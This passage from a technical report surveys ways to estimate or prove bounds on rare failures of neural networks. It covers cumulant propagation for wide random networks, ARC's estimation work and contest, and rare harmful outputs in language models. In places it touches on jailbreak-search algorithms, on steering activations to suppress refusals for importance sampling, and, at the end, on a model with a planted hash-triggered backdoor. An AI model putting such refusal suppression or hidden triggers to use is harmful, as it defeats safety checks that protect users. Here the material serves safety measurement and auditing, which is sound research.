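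In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with 512 ReLU units that adds numbers modulo 59. They found that the units together approximate an integral, with each unit supplying one rectangle under a curve. They proved that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the curve's frequency, but the actual error is 3% to 5%. Here too, the errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too dense in one place and too sparse in the next, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this effect quickly.

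In all these studies, people had to devise the proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically. It uses a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes the activations in every layer of the first as combinations of a shared set of features. If a layer magnifies differences by a factor of at most K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in the layer.

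The researchers tried this on a language model that writes simple stories. It has 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the network that finds the largest number. They got meaningful bounds within single layers of units, but not for the whole model. Much of the difficulty is that several features influence the same unit at once. Penalizing this when training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but also raised the crosscoder's error in reproducing the activations by 20%. The researchers found similar trade-offs in larger models, but again did not bound a whole model's performance.

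*BlockCert* (2025) applies a similar layer-by-layer formula to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The formula has a computer-checked proof, but the errors entered into it are measured on a set of test prompts, and the limits on how much each layer magnifies those errors are partly assumed. The paper therefore claims no guarantee for all possible inputs.

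## Wide random networks: estimating the average output without sampling

Estimates that presume independence, which ARC prefers to proofs, are most developed for untrained networks. Training usually starts from random weights, and at that point a network contains no learned patterns for an estimate to miss. One example is a fully connected ReLU network of width 256, meaning that every layer has 256 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all 256 values in the previous layer. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/256, a standard choice that keeps the values at about the same size from layer to layer. The inputs are 256 independent standard normal numbers.

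One unit in the first layer, before its ReLU, computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₅₆x₂₅₆.

Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3. Interval arithmetic then gives a worst-case upper bound of 3(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₅₆|) on the output, which is about 54 because the weights have an average absolute value of about 0.07. The bound is tight because the output reaches it at one corner of the box of allowed inputs.

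For random inputs, z follows a normal distribution with variance w₁² + w₂² + … + w₂₅₆², which is about 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.4. The maximum of 54 is therefore about 38 standard deviations out, and z exceeds it with probability around 10⁻³²⁰. No better analysis could lower the 54, because it is the correct answer to the worst-case question, but it is nearly useless for the average case. The box also excludes about half of all random inputs, because they have at least one value outside it. The gap is wider in the second layer, where interval bound propagation would give a typical unit a range that extends about 490 to either side of its centre, while the unit's typical value is still about 1.4.

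*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the mean output of a wide random multilayer perceptron (MLP), or fully connected network, without running it on any inputs. The mean is over random inputs, with the weights fixed. Averaging over the weights as well would give zero by symmetry.

### Presuming independence

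In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described the principle behind such estimates, the *presumption of independence*. When mathematicians can't prove something, they often treat quantities as independent until someone points out how they are related. Gabriel Wu (2025) illustrates the principle in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* by estimating the number of completed Sudoku grids.

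A completed grid has 81 digits, and each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine 3-by-3 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the grid with digits, and any given row, column or box comes out right with probability 9!/9⁹, about one in a thousand. If the 27 conditions were independent, the number of valid grids would be

9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷ ≈ 0.00003,

so there would be no Sudoku puzzles. Gabriel Wu's second estimate starts from grids whose boxes are all correct, and presumes independence only for the rows and columns. It gives about 15,000. The true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹.

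The second estimate leaves out a simple relation. In three boxes side by side, every digit appears exactly three times, so if two of the rows are correct, the third must be too. One can therefore treat each such group of three rows or three columns as a single condition. Assuming only that these six conditions are independent gives 6.66 × 10²¹, within 0.2% of the true number.

Analyzing a neural network requires choosing which relations between units to track. Wu and colleagues track those among small groups of units and presume that the rest don't matter.

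### Carrying cumulants from layer to layer

They describe these relations with *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. In general, a cumulant measures how a group of variables moves together beyond what smaller groups already account for. For two variables,

E[XY] = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X, Y],

where κ stands for a cumulant, so κ[X, Y] is the covariance. For three variables with mean zero, the third-order cumulant is E[XYZ]. A normal distribution has no cumulants above the second order, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

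*Cumulant propagation*, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu also introduced, carries the cumulants up to some order K through the network:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other cumulants.
2. Apply the weights. This step is exact for the cumulants being tracked. If the values in one layer have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, their weighted sums have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants change in the same way, with three copies of W.
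3. Apply the ReLUs. This step is approximate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the output, and return the means.

With K = 2 the method is called *covariance propagation*, and step 3 treats the inputs to the ReLUs as jointly normal. Let Z be one of them, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let α = μ/σ. Then

E[ReLU(Z)] = μΦ(α) + σφ(α),

E[ReLU(Z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(α) is the probability below α. The variance is the second line minus the square of the first.

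For the covariances, Wu and colleagues use a *Hermite expansion*, which writes the ReLU as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a normal distribution. This turns the covariance of two outputs into a series in c, the covariance of the two inputs:

Cov[ReLU(Z₁), ReLU(Z₂)] = a₁b₁c + a₂b₂c²/2 + a₃b₃c³/6 + …

The a's depend only on the mean and variance of Z₁, and the b's only on those of Z₂. The first coefficient, a₁, is the probability that Z₁ is positive. Covariance propagation keeps only the first term.

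Keeping only the first term loses little in a wide random network. Two different units in a layer have a typical correlation of about 1/√n, where n is the width. At width 256 this is 1/16, and the first term accounts for 98% of the covariance if the units have mean zero. That share rises as the network gets wider.

The approximation fails when Z₁ and Z₂ are the same unit, because c is then a variance, which doesn't shrink with width. For a unit with mean zero, the first term gives an output variance of 0.25σ² at any width, but the true value is 0.34σ². The same problem affects every higher-order cumulant in which a unit appears more than once. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the powers of a unit's output as separate variables. For K = 2, this means computing the mean square exactly, as in the second formula above. When K is odd, they also track one extra number from the next order up, which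 for K = 1 is the sum of the variances. When they removed both corrections, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

### One small layer by hand

A network with two standard normal inputs is enough to show the steps. Let

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂,

y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂),

and let the output be ReLU(y). Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the formulas give each of the first two ReLUs a mean of 0.399 and a mean square of 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. Each unit is positive half the time, so the first term of the series gives a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. Then y has mean 0 and variance

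0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382,

or a standard deviation of 0.618. Treating y as normal gives an estimated mean output of 0.618 × 0.399 = 0.246.

The true mean is 0.178. Ignoring the covariance would have given 0.329, so tracking it removes more than half of the error. Most of the remaining error comes from treating y as normal, when it is exactly 0 more than a third of the time, whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative. In a wide network, each weighted sum has hundreds of terms instead of two, so its distribution is much closer to normal.

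### Comparison with sampling

Higher-order cumulants correct for the remaining departures from a bell curve, but a layer of 256 units has about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. Many of these are equal because the order of the units doesn't matter. With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n^K as the width n grows, and the running time rises like n^(K+1). For K of 3 or more, a *factorized* version compresses the largest table and reduces the time to about n^K.

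Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations, so the total is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the factorized version reaches the same error in time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem requires the depth to stay fixed while the width grows, and ε² to be no larger than order 1/n². The activation functions must be polynomials, which rules out ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect that the proof can be extended. The error is an average over random weights. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't establish how wide a network has to be before the factorized version is faster than sampling.

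They therefore tested it on ReLU networks of width 256, measuring compute in arithmetic operations. They estimated each network's true average output by running it on about 17 billion random inputs. With one hidden layer, the method is exact. With two, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of operations, and with four, around 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard refinement that spreads the samples more evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

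By the published operation counts, K = 1 takes about as much computation as two runs of a network with four hidden layers, and K = 2 takes about as much as 700 runs.

The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows at most like (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. At that rate, with K = 4, doubling the depth would multiply the error by 16, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. The method also does badly on narrow networks, where raising K can make the estimate worse.

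On current GPUs, the method still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but its advantage in running time was generally smaller than the operation counts suggest. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method is often slower than sampling. Most of the running time goes to a small share of the operations, which run inefficiently in Python. The published counts also exclude redundant work that the current program does but a better one would skip. So the factors of 10 to 1,000 describe what well-optimized software might achieve.

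### Rare events

Wu and colleagues also replaced the last ReLU with a test for whether its input exceeds 3, so the mean output becomes the probability of a rare event. They compared the method, with K = 3, to 5,695 sampling runs, which use a similar number of operations.

When the true probability is 100 times lower than 1/5,695, or about 1.8 in a million, sampling returns zero in 99 cases out of 100 because none of the 5,695 runs produces the event. In the remaining case, it usually returns a figure 100 times too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% at this probability. It remained more accurate than the other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. Below that, no method did much better than always guessing zero.

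The third-order cumulants matter here because small departures from a bell curve have the most effect in the tails. A normal variable exceeds its mean by four standard deviations about 3 times in 100,000. By the usual correction formula, a slight skew, with a third cumulant of 0.1 in standard units, roughly doubles that probability, although a plot of the distribution would look almost the same. When Wu and colleagues fitted a normal curve to sampled values of the last unit's input, most of the error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant from samples helped, but calculating it from the weights was more accurate.

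For comparison, if 5,695 runs all miss the event, the 3/N rule puts an upper bound of about 5 in 10,000 on its probability, with 95% confidence. The cumulant estimate can be hundreds of times lower than this bound and still be roughly right, but it has no confidence level. The 30% error is an average over many random networks, so the error for any one of them may be larger.

### A contest on deeper networks

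Later in 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a public contest to find better estimates for random ReLU networks. ARC said its own methods "break down as the depth grows". Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling altogether.

The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's summary of the published entries, suggests why. In one team's measurements, cumulant propagation with K = 3 beat sampling by a factor of 46 at depth 4, but only by 1.3 at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The K = 4 version ran out of memory at that depth even with 122 gigabytes.

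Another contestant found that covariance propagation had a consistent bias on these deep networks. Multiplying by 0.992 cut the mean squared error to about a third, which made the method as accurate as tracking third-order cumulants with 1/500 of the computation. The contestant fitted this factor by comparing estimates with known answers, and nobody had derived it from theory, so there is no reason to expect the same factor on a different kind of network.

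Some entries combined the two approaches. One used covariance-style calculations to predict the average activations in the sixth layer, measured how far the sampled activations differed from that prediction, and subtracted the corresponding error from the output. This made sampling about 2.4 times as efficient. The summary covers only what contestants chose to publish, and the leaders had published nothing.

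The organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep for the second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October 2026. They said this was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that estimates of this kind can keep up with sampling on any network, trained or not. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls this the *matching sampling principle*. It concerns an estimator G for a given network design, which receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, but no longer. The principle holds that for every choice of weights there is an explanation with which G meets three requirements at every error tolerance ε:

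- G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what averaging 1/ε² random runs would achieve.
- G is mechanistic.

ARC's first version had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the mean output itself. To close it, the final version gives the network a second input and requires G to do well on average over random values of that input. A short explanation can't contain the mean output for every value.

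"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but loosely, a mechanistic estimator derives its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose that a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, that a rough calculation puts its mean output at 0, and that 100 test runs all return 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ. Without an explanation of why the network always returns 1, the 100 runs don't justify changing the estimate for the other inputs. ARC adds that a mechanistic estimator may still select the inputs it examines at random.

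ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 input bits. A rough calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. That difference is too large to be chance if all 2¹⁰⁰ outputs behaved like independent coin tosses, and about 10,000 samples would reveal it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which makes those parts correlated. The explanation can then describe the correlation, and the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then identify those bits, and the estimator can check every combination. In both cases, the estimator needs no more time than sampling.

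The argument makes the principle plausible but also hard to refute. If an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC says the explanation left out some of the structure. No single failure can disprove this, because neither "mechanistic" nor a complete explanation has been defined. The principle is easier to test in specific cases. Results for wide, shallow random networks support it, and Wu and colleagues list very deep and very narrow random networks as open problems.

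Even if the principle is true, someone still has to find the explanation. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm builds the explanation during the network's training, taking about as long as the training does.

### Why trained networks are harder

The bound of 54 is sound for one particular set of weights, but the cumulant propagation theorem covers only the average over random weights. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but this doesn't show whether a given network is among them, or whether its estimate is too high or too low. Sampling gives a separate confidence bound on a failure rate for each network, trained or untrained.

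Training also removes the reason to expect that low-order cumulants are enough. Take three variables, each equal to 1 or −1. The first two are coin tosses and the third is their product. Every pair is independent, so all the covariances are zero, but the third-order cumulant is 1. Now consider a unit that computes

ReLU(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ − 2),

which is 1 if all three variables are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its true mean is 1/4. If the third variable were a separate coin toss, the mean would be 1/8. Covariance propagation returns 0.107 in both cases, because it can't tell them apart. With K = 3 it could, but a similar relation among ten variables would not appear below the tenth order, and no computer can store all the tenth-order cumulants of a wide layer. In a random network such relations are weak. Training may strengthen particular ones because they are useful.

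ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would carry the result from one stage of training to the next, is still missing. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which higher-order cumulants to track, and to update that advice with each training step. One idea is to describe the weights as random draws from a more structured distribution, so that the estimator treats only the remaining randomness as noise. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

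In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using a cumulant estimate of the average error instead of an average over samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because sampling errors tend to average out over many steps while the estimate's bias doesn't. The method's guarantees also apply only to the random starting point.

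ARC ultimately wants to use such estimates to train AI systems to avoid catastrophic behaviour too rare to appear in samples. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. If the plan fails, the director sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

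## Language models: estimating outputs too rare to sample

People send large language models billions of queries a day. If a model fails on one query in 100 million, a tester who tries a million queries has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. But at a billion queries a day, users will see

10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ = 10

failures a day on average. By the 3/N rule, a tester needs about 300 million clean runs to limit the rate to 10⁻⁸, and someone has to check every answer. Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs.

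A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A program then either takes the token with the highest logit or draws one at random, with higher-logit tokens more likely. Randomness can come from the choice of query, the sampling of the answer, or both.

### One next token, random inputs

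*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a model outputs a given target token when its input is random. The models always output the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input. Wu and Hilton used transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each of their eight input distributions draws every token independently, for example from hexadecimal strings or Spanish text.

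To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) per distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With plain sampling, a token of probability 10⁻⁷ would appear in only about one out of 150 tests of that size. If it never appeared, the 3/N rule would give an upper bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ on its probability, which is above the whole target range.

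*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that produces the target more often, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, then

Pr[target] = mean of (p(x)/q(x)) × 1[the model outputs the target on x], with x drawn from q,

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an input has four tokens, and the model outputs the target exactly when all four are "blue", which has probability 0.01 at each position. The target's true probability is 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸. A tester who raises the probability of "blue" to 0.5 will see the target in about one run out of 16. Each such run gets the weight (0.01/0.5)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimate is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷/16 = 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 runs, its standard error is 12%. Plain sampling would need about 7 billion runs to reach the same standard error.

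The method depends on knowing which tokens produce the target. Suppose four "green" tokens also produce it, and "green" has probability 0.02 at each position. The true probability is now 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. But the tester's distribution favours "blue" and gives "green" a probability of only about 0.01, so four greens come up about once in 100 million runs. Nearly every test of 1,000 runs will still give an estimate of about 10⁻⁸, 17 times too low. The estimate is correct on average only because about one test in 100,000 samples four greens and returns about 0.015.

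As with CountingProVe's counts for the collision-avoidance networks, Markov's inequality gives a lower confidence bound. With 95% confidence, the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. There is no matching upper bound, which a safety claim needs.

Wu and Hilton tested two ways of choosing q. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the model's gradients to work out how much each token at each position raises the target's logit on average, and gives higher probability to the tokens that raise it more. It treats positions separately, so it can miss a target that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being equal. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs, using a random walk that changes one token at a time and spends more time on inputs where the target's logit is high. Its steps come from an algorithm for finding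 *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

### Recombining activations

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. This is the presumption of independence again, and Wu and Hilton built a method on it called *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD):

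1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the activations just before the last step, which turns them into logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that different directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that makes the model output the target. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, as if the two were independent. This gives n², or 4.3 billion, artificial activations.
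5. Return the share of them that produce the target.

Sorting the a's avoids checking every pair individually. Suppose the target needs a large a and an unusual b, and each occurs on one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about 6.6 of each, which gives about 43 successful pairs out of 4.3 billion, or an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸. This estimate is correct if a and b are independent. If the large a and the unusual b always occur on the same inputs, the true probability is 10⁻⁴, and if they never do, it is zero. Rescaling removes correlations but not every kind of dependence. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved at first but then levelled off, still behind importance sampling, so the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

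They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The score is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose probabilities they knew. The table shows average scores after this adjustment. "Constant" means giving the same best guess for every token, which is about what plain sampling achieves here.

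| Layers | Constant | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, with ITGIS ahead on the smallest and MHIS on the larger two. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one, barely beat the constant. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability, which on the 4-layer model correspond to being off by a typical factor of about 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant.

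They remain interested in methods like QLD because developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, whereas QLD doesn't need to find any bad inputs.

### The ranking without calibration

The fitted adjustment requires known probabilities, which nobody would have for a real rare failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scores the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark. It replaces the original score with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero and can be set to penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

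They also introduced GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting, described earlier for noisy images, to activations instead of inputs. The levels measure how close the target's logit is to the highest logit. The random walk follows a distribution fitted to real activations, with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

The table gives average losses, where lower is better. The two halves use different scales.

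| Layers | Penalty | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about equal | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | about equal | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | about equal | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | heavier for underestimates | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | heavier for underestimates | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | heavier for underestimates | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

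Importance sampling, the winner in 2024, comes last here. For the rarest tokens it often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate collapsed to zero, and there was no longer a fitted formula to turn that zero into a reasonable guess. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the original QLD program, which improved its results.)

QLD rarely returned zero but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. GA-AMLS therefore has the lower loss when the loss function penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, while QLD does better when it penalizes underestimates more.

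GA-AMLS's lead in the upper half is uncertain because the "true" values are imprecise. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. GA-AMLS also took about seven minutes per token on the 2-layer model, compared with just over a second for QLD.

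GA-AMLS's estimates also depend on the shape assumed for the tails. In a test with 12 tokens on hexadecimal inputs, it underestimated 8% of the probabilities by a factor of 1,000 or more when it used a heavier-tailed distribution than the normal, and 92% when it used the normal. Repeating a run doesn't reveal such errors, because over five runs per token, GA-AMLS and QLD each gave nearly the same answer every time, whether it was right or wrong.

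### Erring on the high side

An auditor who decides whether a model may be released might well prefer QLD. An estimate ten times too high leads to an unnecessary investigation, but one ten times too low may lead the auditor to approve a dangerous model.

A tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound, because a sound bound can't be too low for any token. On hexadecimal inputs to the 2-layer model, QLD's average loss under the heavier penalty was about 14,600. An estimate a million times too high adds only about 13, so at least one estimate must have been more than 14,000 times too low. Multiplying every QLD estimate by 100 for safety would still have left that one too low.

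The bias can also go in either direction. In the two-neuron example, changing one sign turned an overestimate into an underestimate. QLD's overestimates come from how activations depend on each other in these models, and a different model could lead it to underestimate.

### Forecasts from small test sets

All of these experiments used tiny models and a single output token. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's publicly released models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It assigned each query the probability that a randomly sampled answer shows the bad behaviour. A query that the model refuses in every test may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer.

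The riskiest queries matter most, and a larger set of queries contains riskier ones. Jones and colleagues found that if one query in n has a probability of at least P of getting a harmful answer, −log P falls by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if one query in 10 reaches 10⁻⁸ and one in 100 reaches 10⁻⁶, the exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives exponents of 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5, so the worst query in 100,000 should get a harmful answer about three times in 1,000. The method itself fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test set. It relies on extreme-value theory, so it depends on the same kind of assumption about unseen tails as the execution-time curves.

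To test the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the riskiest ones.

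Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. A single run of the model is enough to compute this probability, but it excludes answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. They predicted when some query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed one half, and were correct 75% of the time.

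Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk of failure across many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to fail. A million independent queries that each fail with probability 10⁻⁶ produce one failure on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because checking a forecast at a billion queries would take too much compute.

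### Rare answers to a single prompt

The forecasts need a probability for each query, but drawing thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability by importance sampling over answers. Here the query is fixed, and only the model's answer is random.

Five open models were asked 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

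To find harmful answers with fewer samples, researchers build an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes refusals less likely. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the two versions differ too much, a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate. To limit the difference, they can mix the two models' probabilities at each token or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

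The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For instance, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller values, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one question. Their comparison with plain sampling can't confirm the smallest values, because it used 10,000 samples per question and left out questions for which those samples contained no harmful answer. A second language model classifies answers as harmful or not, and its errors carry over into the estimates.

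Rewording a question can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ of answering harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of the question, and the worst had a probability of 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. A tiny probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when a user asks the same thing in other words.

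In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also fixed the prompt, but didn't need an unsafe model. They studied TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, and asked how often it continues one opening sentence with text that is very hard to read. Their method is a random walk over completions. Each step cuts the current text, generates a new ending with the model, and accepts or rejects the result using a rule that favours text that is harder to read. They then weight the samples to correct for this preference.

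With about 400 million generated tokens, the walks measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could with the same number. They also exposed a failure in which the model repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times and still gives the text a fairly high probability.

Dorman and colleagues attach 96% confidence intervals to their estimates, computed by re-estimating each value from random selections of the walks. These intervals are reliable only if the walks have run long enough to explore the possible texts. When they doubled the length of the walks, some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which makes them heuristic estimates in this report's terms.

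### Proved limits on a model's answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on such a probability for a fixed prompt. It uses branch and bound, as Boetius and colleagues do for small networks, but splits the set of possible answers instead of the set of inputs. The model computes the exact probability of every next token, so the method does not need to assume a distribution.

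BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished answer, runs the model once to get the probabilities of all its continuations, and adds those continuations to the tree. When an answer is complete, a fixed program checks whether it is acceptable. The probability that the model gives an acceptable answer is at least the total probability of the answers that have passed, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

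Suppose a model replies "Sorry." with probability 0.7, begins with "Sure" with probability 0.2 and begins in some other way with probability 0.1. If the checker accepts "Sorry.", the probability of a harmless reply is between 0.7 and 1. If 60% of the replies that begin with "Sure" turn out to be one particular harmful answer, that answer has probability 0.12, and the upper limit falls to 0.88. These limits are certain, but only for what the checker classifies as harmful.

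Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for toxic language, insecure code and leaks of private data. They call a prompt risky if the probability of a bad answer exceeds a chosen level. BEAVER proved this risk for up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier with the same budget.

Proving that failures are very rare is much harder, because the tree must account for nearly all the probability. If every token had just two equally likely continuations, each 30-token answer would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹. To prove that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸, BEAVER would have to examine nearly all of the billion possible answers.

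Each of these proofs covers one prompt. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw a random sample from a distribution of adversarial prompts, run BEAVER on each, and compute a confidence bound on the share of the distribution that is risky. For every model and task, that share was at least 42% at 95% confidence. BEAVER proves its verdict on each sampled prompt, but the inference from the sample to the distribution is statistical, so the 3/N rule applies. Even if BEAVER proved every sampled prompt safe, showing that the risky share is at most 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million samples.

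## A hidden trigger: what can be certified when someone chooses the input

The rare failures in the last section were accidents, but someone could also plant one on purpose. Suppose a model behaves well on every input except those whose cryptographic hash equals a secret value of k bits. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a fixed number of bits, and no known method of finding an input with a given hash is much faster than trying inputs one after another. Whoever planted the trigger may know an input that sets it off, but nobody else does.

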